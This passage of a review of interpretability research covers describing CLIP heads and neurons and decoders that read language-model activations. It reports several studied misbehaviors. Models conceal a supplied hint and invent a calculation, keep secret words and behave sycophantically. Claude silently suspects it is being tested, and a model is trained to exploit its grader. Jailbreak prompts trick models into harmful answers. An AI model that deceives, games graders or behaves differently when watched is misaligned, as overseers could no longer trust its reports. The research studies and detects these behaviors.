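A head outputs a different vector for each image. To describe the head, one needs to know how these vectors vary. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the directions of greatest variation, but those directions have no names. The researchers' algorithm, TextSpan, restricts the choice to directions that belong to candidate sentences:

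1. Collect the head's outputs for many images, and compute the dot product of each output with each candidate sentence's embedding.
2. Choose the sentence whose dot products vary most across the images.
3. Remove that sentence's direction from all the outputs and all the remaining candidates.
4. Repeat until there are enough sentences.

Suppose a head has the outputs (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for four images, after subtracting the average. The candidates are "red" at (1, 0), "reddish" at (0.8, 0.6) and "round" at (0, 1). The dot products with "red" are 2, −2, 0 and 0, which have a variance of (4 + 4) / 4 = 2. The variance is 1.46 for "reddish" and 0.5 for "round", so TextSpan chooses "red".

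Without the third step, "reddish" would come next, although it adds little to "red". That step removes the "red" direction by setting every first coordinate to zero. The outputs become (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and "reddish" becomes (0, 0.6). Its variance falls to 0.18, while "round" stays at 0.5, so "round" comes second. D5 had no such step, so it could return two near-identical complaints about airline staff.

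For some heads, the top sentences clearly belong together. One head's first five are "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval", "Rectangular object" and "A sphere". Other heads have lists of colors, letters, places or numbers of objects. But another head's list is less coherent, beginning with "A pin", "A thimble", "A bookmark" and "Picture taken in Rwanda".

### How good the descriptions are

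The researchers replaced each late head's output with its projection onto that head's chosen sentences, which discards any variation the sentences don't cover, and averaged out the rest of the network. With 60 sentences per head, ViT-L kept an accuracy of 72.77 percent. ViT-L divides 1,024 numbers per token among 16 heads, so a head's output can vary in only about 64 directions. Because 60 sentences cover nearly all of them, this accuracy is less informative than the comparison with other candidate pools. At every number of sentences from 10 to 60, ChatGPT's sentences preserved more accuracy than common English words or random directions did.

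This experiment measures how much information the sentences retain together, so it can't confirm that any one of them correctly names what a head represents. Heatmaps showing how much each image patch contributes to a sentence's score give more direct evidence. If the sentence is right, its heatmap should highlight the part of the image it describes. For a photo of the Eiffel Tower, one location head's strongest sentence was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches responsible were those showing the tower.

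The same heatmaps, summed over all heads, can separate an object from its background. On 4,276 ImageNet photos with hand-drawn outlines, they reached a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 54.5, compared with 47.5 for the best earlier method. This score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the total area they cover, so 100 is a perfect match. The result supports the split into patches but does not depend on TextSpan's labels for the heads.

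### Removing the background from Waterbirds

The labels for the heads were tested separately on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbird and landbird photos pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to rely on the background and misclassify a landbird on water. If some heads represent location, removing them should make CLIP rely less on the background.

Gandelsman and colleagues read TextSpan's sentences, assigned each head a role by hand, and mean-ablated all the heads they had marked as representing locations. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result. The table gives each model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

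| Model | Unchanged | Best random ablation | Location heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

ViT-L gained 25 points, but a lucky random choice of heads gained 10, so only about 15 points can be attributed to the labels. The other two models gained much less. ViT-L's improvement was concentrated where it should be, on images where bird and background did not match. Accuracy rose on landbirds over water and on waterbirds over land (from 66.2 to 77.8 percent), and changed by at most a point on matching images. In ViT-H, accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8 to 62.3 percent, presumably because the water had been helping the model identify them.

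Random ablations may have helped because CLIP contains heads that worsen its performance on particular tasks. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed the heads of a Chinese version of CLIP one at a time. Suppressing a single head raised the model's average recall on caption-to-image retrieval from 79.9 percent to as much as 81.1 percent. They then used an automatic search to choose which heads to suppress, without using descriptions of the heads, and improved retrieval on several datasets. Better accuracy after an ablation is therefore weak evidence for a head's label unless the experiment also tests the effect of ablating other heads, as the Waterbirds experiment did.

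Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads have no clear role. They suggest that such a head may represent nothing coherent, that the pool may lack the right sentence, or that several heads may have a clear role only in combination. The fixed pool limits TextSpan, which can only return sentences already in it. After seeing the first results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more sentences about colors, letters and other patterns, so the pool partly reflects what they had already found.

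### Describing single neurons

The MLPs contain thousands of neurons but have almost no direct effect on the model's output. Switching neurons off also works poorly, because other neurons often represent the same concept and later layers compensate for the loss. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), by the same three researchers, therefore presented another way to describe neurons.

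They looked instead at the path from a neuron through the later attention heads to the output. When a neuron fires on token i with activation pᵢ, it adds pᵢ times a fixed vector w to that token's running sum. A later head gives the token a weight aᵢ, multiplies it by W and passes the result to the class token. The neuron's second-order effect is the total over all tokens and all heads in later layers:

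φ = Σ (pᵢ aᵢ) × (P W w).

Only the first bracket depends on the image. If a neuron has an activation of 2 on one patch and a later attention head gives that patch a weight of 0.3, this path adds 0.6 times the fixed vector P W w to the embedding.

In ViT-B-32, a small version of CLIP with 12 layers, the effects are largest in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2 percent of images, and the effect points in roughly the same direction each time. Replacing it with a multiple of one fixed direction, plus a constant, barely reduces accuracy.

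Mean-ablating the second-order effects of one layer's neurons reduced accuracy to 29.6 percent, while ablating the neurons themselves reduced it to 52.3 percent. The lower figure reflects how much information normally travels along these paths when the later layers cannot compensate, rather than the damage that losing the neurons would do.

Because each neuron has a single direction, the researchers could write that direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings, with some negative weights. With 128 texts per neuron, the model came close to its original accuracy. A list of 128 texts is too long to be a short description, so in practice people read the first few. For one neuron, these included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and its strongest images showed both boats and cars. Many other neurons also combined unrelated concepts.

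Gandelsman and colleagues used these combinations to predict CLIP's mistakes. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they found the neurons that most affect the choice and collected words that those neurons link to the wrong class. A language model described scenes containing a dog and some of these words, and an image generator drew them. CLIP mistook the dog for a deer in 22.7 of 100 images on average, compared with 3.3 when the words were chosen for their similarity to the classes and 0.3 when they came from random neurons. On the four other pairs, the method fooled CLIP only 5 to 8 percent of the time, still more often than any of the alternatives. This is better evidence of faithfulness than matching pictures to words, because the descriptions led to new images on which the model failed as predicted.

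Using the neurons also improved segmentation slightly, from an mIoU of 58.1 with the 2023 method to 59.0 on the same model. The second-order analysis omits a neuron's effects on other neurons and on where later heads attend.

### Later tests and extensions

Assigning roles to heads by hand takes more work as models grow. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, automated the task for six CLIP models. ChatGPT names the concept shared by a head's top five TextSpan sentences, and three other language models judge whether each sentence fits it. All five sentences fit the concept for 32.8 percent of the late heads in a ViT-L model and 16.7 percent in a ViT-B-32, so most of these heads have no single clear theme by this standard.

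Madasu and colleagues also disabled heads, because agreement among a head's five sentences doesn't prove that the head represents the concept they share. In one model, disabling the heads labeled as representing locations lowered accuracy at recognizing the country in a photo from 22.8 to 14.1 percent, while disabling heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. Disabling heads with consistent sentences usually did more harm than disabling the rest, but in one ViT-B-16, disabling the least consistent heads did more harm on a simple object recognition task.

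The finding that the last few layers produce nearly all of the direct effect on the output does not hold for all image models. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) extended the decomposition to models that have no text network by learning to translate each component's output into CLIP's space. In models trained on ImageNet, accuracy reached zero only after they had ablated more than half the layers. They also found that one component often represents several features and one feature is often spread over several components, so they score every pairing of component and feature instead of assigning each component a role. The translation is rough, and for one model whose components they could also label directly, fewer than one in five of the translated labels exactly matched the direct ones.

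In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) studied an older type of image network and described pairs of a neuron and an attention head that passes on its signal. Using one direction per pair preserved the model's full accuracy of 70.7 percent, whereas using one direction per neuron gave 66.9 percent. Some pairs are more specific than their neurons. For example, one neuron responds to butterflies in general, and one of its pairs responds to butterflies on clothing. The text description of that pair has "butterfly" at the top but no word for clothing. The researchers identified the narrower meaning from the images to which the pair contributes most.

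Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, address a known weakness of CLIP, which can mistake a cat for a goose if someone writes "Goose" across the photo. The 2023 work had already found heads whose sentences were all about letters, but Liu and colleagues consider text-based analysis too superficial to go much further. Instead of using a pool of sentences, they train a relative of the sparse autoencoder on each head's outputs and look at which images activate each feature. Images that activate an object feature resemble one another, while those that activate a text-reading feature have little in common except the writing. Liu and colleagues suppress the heads in which these dissimilar sets of images dominate.

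Suppressing these heads raised average accuracy across five CLIP models from 45.6 to 82.4 percent on one set of photos with misleading labels, and lowered it by one point on ordinary photos. The improvement was larger and more consistent than the one on Waterbirds. However, the method produces sets of example images, and a person has to put their meaning into words.

Heads can also be matched to words in models that write text. In *Head Pursuit* (2025), Basile, Maiorca and colleagues replace CLIP's sentences with the vectors that a language model uses to choose its next word. They use a procedure much like TextSpan to find the vectors that best account for a head's outputs. In Mistral-7B, which has about a thousand heads, one head's top words were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February".

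They then picked the heads that best matched a list of country names and reversed the sign of their outputs. Reversing eight heads noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on questions whose answer is a country, and reduced it less on other questions. Reversing random heads had no significant effect. Reversing 32 heads chosen with a list of offensive words roughly halved the number of toxic replies on one of two test sets and cut it by a third on the other. The user has to supply the list of words, so this method finds only concepts that someone has thought to look for.

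## 2024 to 2026: training language models to read activations

TextSpan picks descriptions from a fixed pool of sentences, while another line of work has a language model write them. Hernandez and colleagues did this for neurons in image networks in 2022, and OpenAI did it for neurons in a language model in 2023. In October 2024 Transluce, a research lab that Steinhardt co-founded, published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. A later Transluce paper, *Predictive Concept Decoders* by Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), explains the scoring. One model describes the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly. A second model sees only the description and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire across new texts. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. As in the Berkeley work on datasets, one model proposes descriptions and another verifies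 them on unseen texts. But the verifier predicts a number instead of telling two sets apart, and the user can no longer state a goal. Someone who wants to know what a model assumes about its user has to search hundreds of thousands of descriptions for the relevant neurons.

### LatentQA: asking the question directly

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) lets a user ask a question about a model's activations in plain language. A second language model, the decoder, receives the question and the activations of the model being studied (the subject model), and writes an answer.

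The decoder can only learn to read activations from examples whose meaning is already known. Pan and colleagues produced these by adding instructions to prompts, since there is little to describe when a model answers in its default style. For example, if "Imagine you are a pirate" comes before the question "What color is the sky?", the model answers "It be blue, matey", so the correct answer to "How will the assistant speak?" is "Like a pirate". OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the 16,732 examples, of which 4,670 were about goals, 3,359 about personas and 8,703 about information in the prompt.

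Training then has three steps:

1. Run the subject model on the prompt and record its activations at layer 15, about halfway through Llama-3-8B.
2. Insert them at layer 0 of the decoder, which starts as a copy of the subject model, and add the question after them.
3. Adjust the decoder's weights to make the correct answer more probable.

The middle layers hold the richest information about meaning, and inserting that information at layer 0 lets the decoder process it with all of its layers.

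A decoder could learn to copy the words "Imagine you are a pirate" from the activations over them. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues masked those activations in part of the training data and gave the decoder only the activations over "What color is the sky?" The task is still possible because attention has already carried some information about the instruction into the later tokens.

In the main test, the subject model had a hidden instruction to pretend to be a famous person or character while it answered ordinary requests. The decoder received only the activations over the user's words, and GPT-4 used the decoder's answers to pick a name from a list of 25. GPT-4 also guessed from the visible dialogue, including the replies. Its accuracy was 10.8 points higher on average with the decoder's answers than with the dialogue. The gap was about 19 points on a list made up entirely of scientists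 and 3 points on an easier list. Larger models did better, with accuracy on the scientists rising from 12 percent at 1 billion parameters to 88 percent at 3 billion and 92 percent at 8 billion.

In a second test, the decoder had to give facts about something named in a text, such as a country's currency. It averaged 70 percent over six kinds of fact, 32.2 points more than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one property from activations. The probes did better only on athletes' playing positions, with 76 percent to the decoder's 65. Pan and colleagues also used the decoder to steer the subject model, adjusting the model until the decoder gave a chosen answer. This reduced the share of sentence pairs in which the model favored the stereotyped version from 64.3 to 60.9 percent.

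Unlike the systems for describing datasets, LatentQA has no verifier. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may make things up, since nobody has the true answers for activations in general, and users cannot see what a particular answer is based on.

### Predictive Concept Decoders: a narrow channel

Huang and colleagues, who include Steinhardt, put an encoder between the subject model and the decoder. For each token, the encoder scores 32,768 learned concepts and passes on only the 16 with the highest scores:

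a′ = E × TopK(W a + b).

Here, a is the token's activation, a list of 4,096 numbers. W and b turn it into one score per concept, TopK keeps the 16 largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and E turns the result back into 4,096 numbers for the decoder. If there were five concepts and TopK kept only two scores, (0.1, 2.3, −0.4, 1.7, 0.9) would become (0, 2.3, 0, 1.7, 0).

The researchers first train the encoder and decoder together on unlabeled web text. The subject model reads 32 tokens, the encoder compresses its activations over the last 16 of them, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. The researchers then freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder on questions about what the subject model assumes about its user, such as their marital status.

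The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to a particular answer. Everything the decoder learns about the subject model comes from a short list of these concepts, because it doesn't receive the original activations. Transluce used its neuron pipeline to describe all 32,768 concepts, so a person can look up which ones were active when the decoder gave a surprising answer. The list shows what information the decoder had, but not which part it used.

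This encoder is most similar to a sparse autoencoder, which learns by rebuilding the activation instead of predicting text. Huang and colleagues trained both on the same text. With less than 36 million tokens, the encoder's concepts were easier to describe than the autoencoder's features. With more data, autoencoders with 50 active features did better, because the concepts stopped improving at around 100 million tokens. Autoencoders trained to preserve the subject model's predictions instead of its activations also leveled off, which suggests that the training objective is the cause. Huang and colleagues suggest that predicting text may be too easy to keep improving the concepts.

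The channel reduced accuracy only slightly on questions about the user's age and gender, two attributes left out of fine-tuning. After 36 million tokens of pretraining, the new decoder did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that read all the activations. A version with a sparse autoencoder as its encoder did poorly.

More demanding tests concerned things the subject model does not report about itself:

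- **Hidden hints.** The model had to name, for example, the 9,973rd prime number, and the prompt supplied the answer as a secret shortcut. When asked how it had found the answer, the model tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoders revealed the hint far more often. The best was the new decoder with its channel removed at test time, followed closely by LatentQA. With the 16-concept limit in place, the decoder managed the task to any real extent only after 72 million tokens of pretraining.
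- **Tricked models.** Some prompts trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. On one type, the new decoder recognized the harmful request in 50 percent of its answers, while all other methods stayed below 30. On the most complicated type, removing the channel more than tripled the decoder's success, so the 16 concepts had left out much of the relevant information.
- **Injected concepts.** The researchers added the direction for a concept, such as oceans, to the activations over the message "Hi." The new decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the model itself. But the sparse autoencoder's features included more directly relevant ones than the encoder's concepts did.

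With the channel removed, the new decoder has the same structure as LatentQA, but it usually did better, apparently because training with the restriction helped it learn to use the activations better.

Two further cases differ in how well the active concepts support the decoder's answers. Llama usually explains its refusals by concern for the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. On 48 of 50 prompts, one active concept had a description that included "mentions of legal or formal contexts". That description lists full stops first, however, so the concept may well be active on harmless prompts too. The evidence is stronger in the second case, where Llama wrongly judged 9.11 to be greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates about 30 percent of the time, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90 percent of cases. Earlier work at Transluce had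 found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected this error.

### Reading the model or rereading the text

Activations contain a lot of information about the input text, and the decoder is itself a language model. If asked about a country's currency, the decoder could recover from the activations that the text mentions Italy, then answer "the euro" using a fact from its own training. The correct answer would not show whether the subject model had also learned that fact. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They define privileged information as information that is available inside a model but not from its inputs and outputs.

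They repeated LatentQA's test on facts and added two comparisons. In one, an ordinary copy of Llama answered from the input text alone. In the other, a separate model reconstructed the text from the activations, and Llama answered from the reconstruction.

| Fact requested | LatentQA decoder | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 79% | 82% | 82% |
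| Food's country | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Athlete's position | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Athlete's sport | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Product's company | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Star's constellation | 41% | 43% | 42% |

The decoder and the text-only model both averaged 64 percent. The decoder's 32-point lead over linear probes is therefore poor evidence that it reads activations well, since the lead could come from general knowledge, which probes lack.

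A second set of experiments gave the two models different knowledge. Li and colleagues invented people, each with a home country, a favorite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the subject model on their biographies. A LatentQA decoder that had not seen the biographies named the right country 72 percent of the time when the attributes fitted the names. Its accuracy fell to 3 percent when the researchers shuffled the attributes, and to zero when they invented the attributes as well.

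They also tried the reverse, training the decoder, but not the subject model, on the invented facts. A faithful decoder should have failed, since it would report only what the subject model represents, but this one gave the invented answers 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute. Even lucky guesses show the decoder drawing on its own training, because only the decoder had been trained on the invented foods and sports.

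The objection is weaker against the test with hidden personas. GPT-4 read the whole visible dialogue and still did worse than the decoder, so the activations must have given the decoder information that the dialogue lacked. But that information came from the hidden instruction, which was also part of the subject model's input. The injected concepts are a cleaner case because the message "Hi." contains no hint of them. Pan and colleagues also cite steering as evidence, because adjustments computed through the decoder would be unlikely to change behavior as intended if the decoder had misread the activations.

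### Activation Oracles

The most direct reply came from Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a LatentQA decoder with broader training. To LatentQA's data they added seven classification tasks, posed as yes-or-no questions, and a task of predicting the text before or after a group of activations, for about a million examples in total. They also changed how activations enter the decoder. Instead of replacing the decoder's own activation h, they add the subject model's activation v to it, scaled to the same length:

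h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|.

They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The word was not in the prompt either, so an oracle could not find it by reconstructing the prompt. The oracle found the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. Across four auditing tasks, the oracles equaled or beat all such methods, and on three they equaled or beat the best method of any kind. Oracles trained only on LatentQA's data came close to the earlier methods on the three secret-keeping tasks.

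On Karvonen and colleagues' version of the invented biographies, the oracles for open models answered about 14 percent of questions correctly, compared with 5 percent for an untrained copy. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. The researchers note that the fine-tuned models' knowledge of these facts was fragile, which may have lowered the scores. The results show that a decoder can recover some knowledge that only the subject model has, but they don't show that it can do so reliably.

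Oracles also tend to answer even when they have little information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of the problem to LatentQA's data, which rewards guessing because many of its questions ask for details that the activations may not contain. In their replacement, a language model splits the subject model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part, and the oracle has to answer it using activations from the first. This change alone raised the score on their benchmark, where 0 means chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. All their changes together raised it to 0.435, though the oracles still frequently made things up.

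Some failures are easier to correct. Some oracles are biased towards answering "no", much as the 2022 system had to correct for a verifier biased towards "yes". On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one oracle's answers were no better than chance, but the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases with a score of 0.83 (chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1). Asking the same question repeatedly can also help. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight agreed, 94.3 percent were right, but only a fifth of the cases had such an answer. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that the best of five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence was to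 have it score every possible answer, which requires listing the answers in advance.

Agreement between repeated answers can't reveal a systematic blind spot. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found one by training oracles on activations from models that hid a word, such as "leaf" or "moon". An oracle trained on one of these models could be worse at finding the word that model hid. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model found the word 94 percent of the time, one trained on a model that hid a different word found it 71 percent of the time, and one trained on a model that hid the same word found it only 35 percent of the time. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a model that hid "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" but could still report "moon".

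A linear probe could still detect the missing word inside the oracle, and undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers made the word more probable again. The oracle had learned not to output the word, perhaps because something present in every training example doesn't help tell the examples apart. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original model and then applied them to altered versions, which avoids this problem. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only five words in one family of models.

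### Natural Language Autoencoders

Anthropic's method does away with questions during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the subject model together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a written explanation z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation ĥ. Both learn to reduce the squared error |h − ĥ|². The researchers report the share of variance explained,

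1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations),

which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it makes no errors. The two models start by learning from summaries of the input text, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reconstructor provides some of the checking that LatentQA lacks, since an explanation gets a high reward only if it helps rebuild the activation. But it can't reliably verify individual claims. Removing a true claim generally increases the reconstruction error more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. The explanations contain false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which training does not reduce. Claims are more reliable when they describe broad themes rather than details, or when they recur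 across neighboring tokens.

The explanations have still led to discoveries that the researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Explanations of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask a question-answering decoder about this. Unprompted explanations also avoid the risk that a question will suggest its own answer.

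The researchers tested some explanations by editing them. In one experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. Like removing links from spam messages in 2022, this tests whether the model uses what the description mentions.

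The method also detected signs that Claude thought it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts had explanations with such signs, and on seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned the possibility in its output. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4 percent. The rate on evaluations generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, so it is useful for comparisons, but it doesn't show how strongly Claude believed it was being tested.

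In the last experiment, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this hidden aim without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The result depended on which layer the method read, and at a later layer the explanations no longer mentioned the grading system. The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already contained knowledge of the flaws. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of its explanations may have come from that knowledge. This matters little to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, because both copies learned the same things, but it matters more for the claim that the model was using that knowledge when it gave a particular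 answer.
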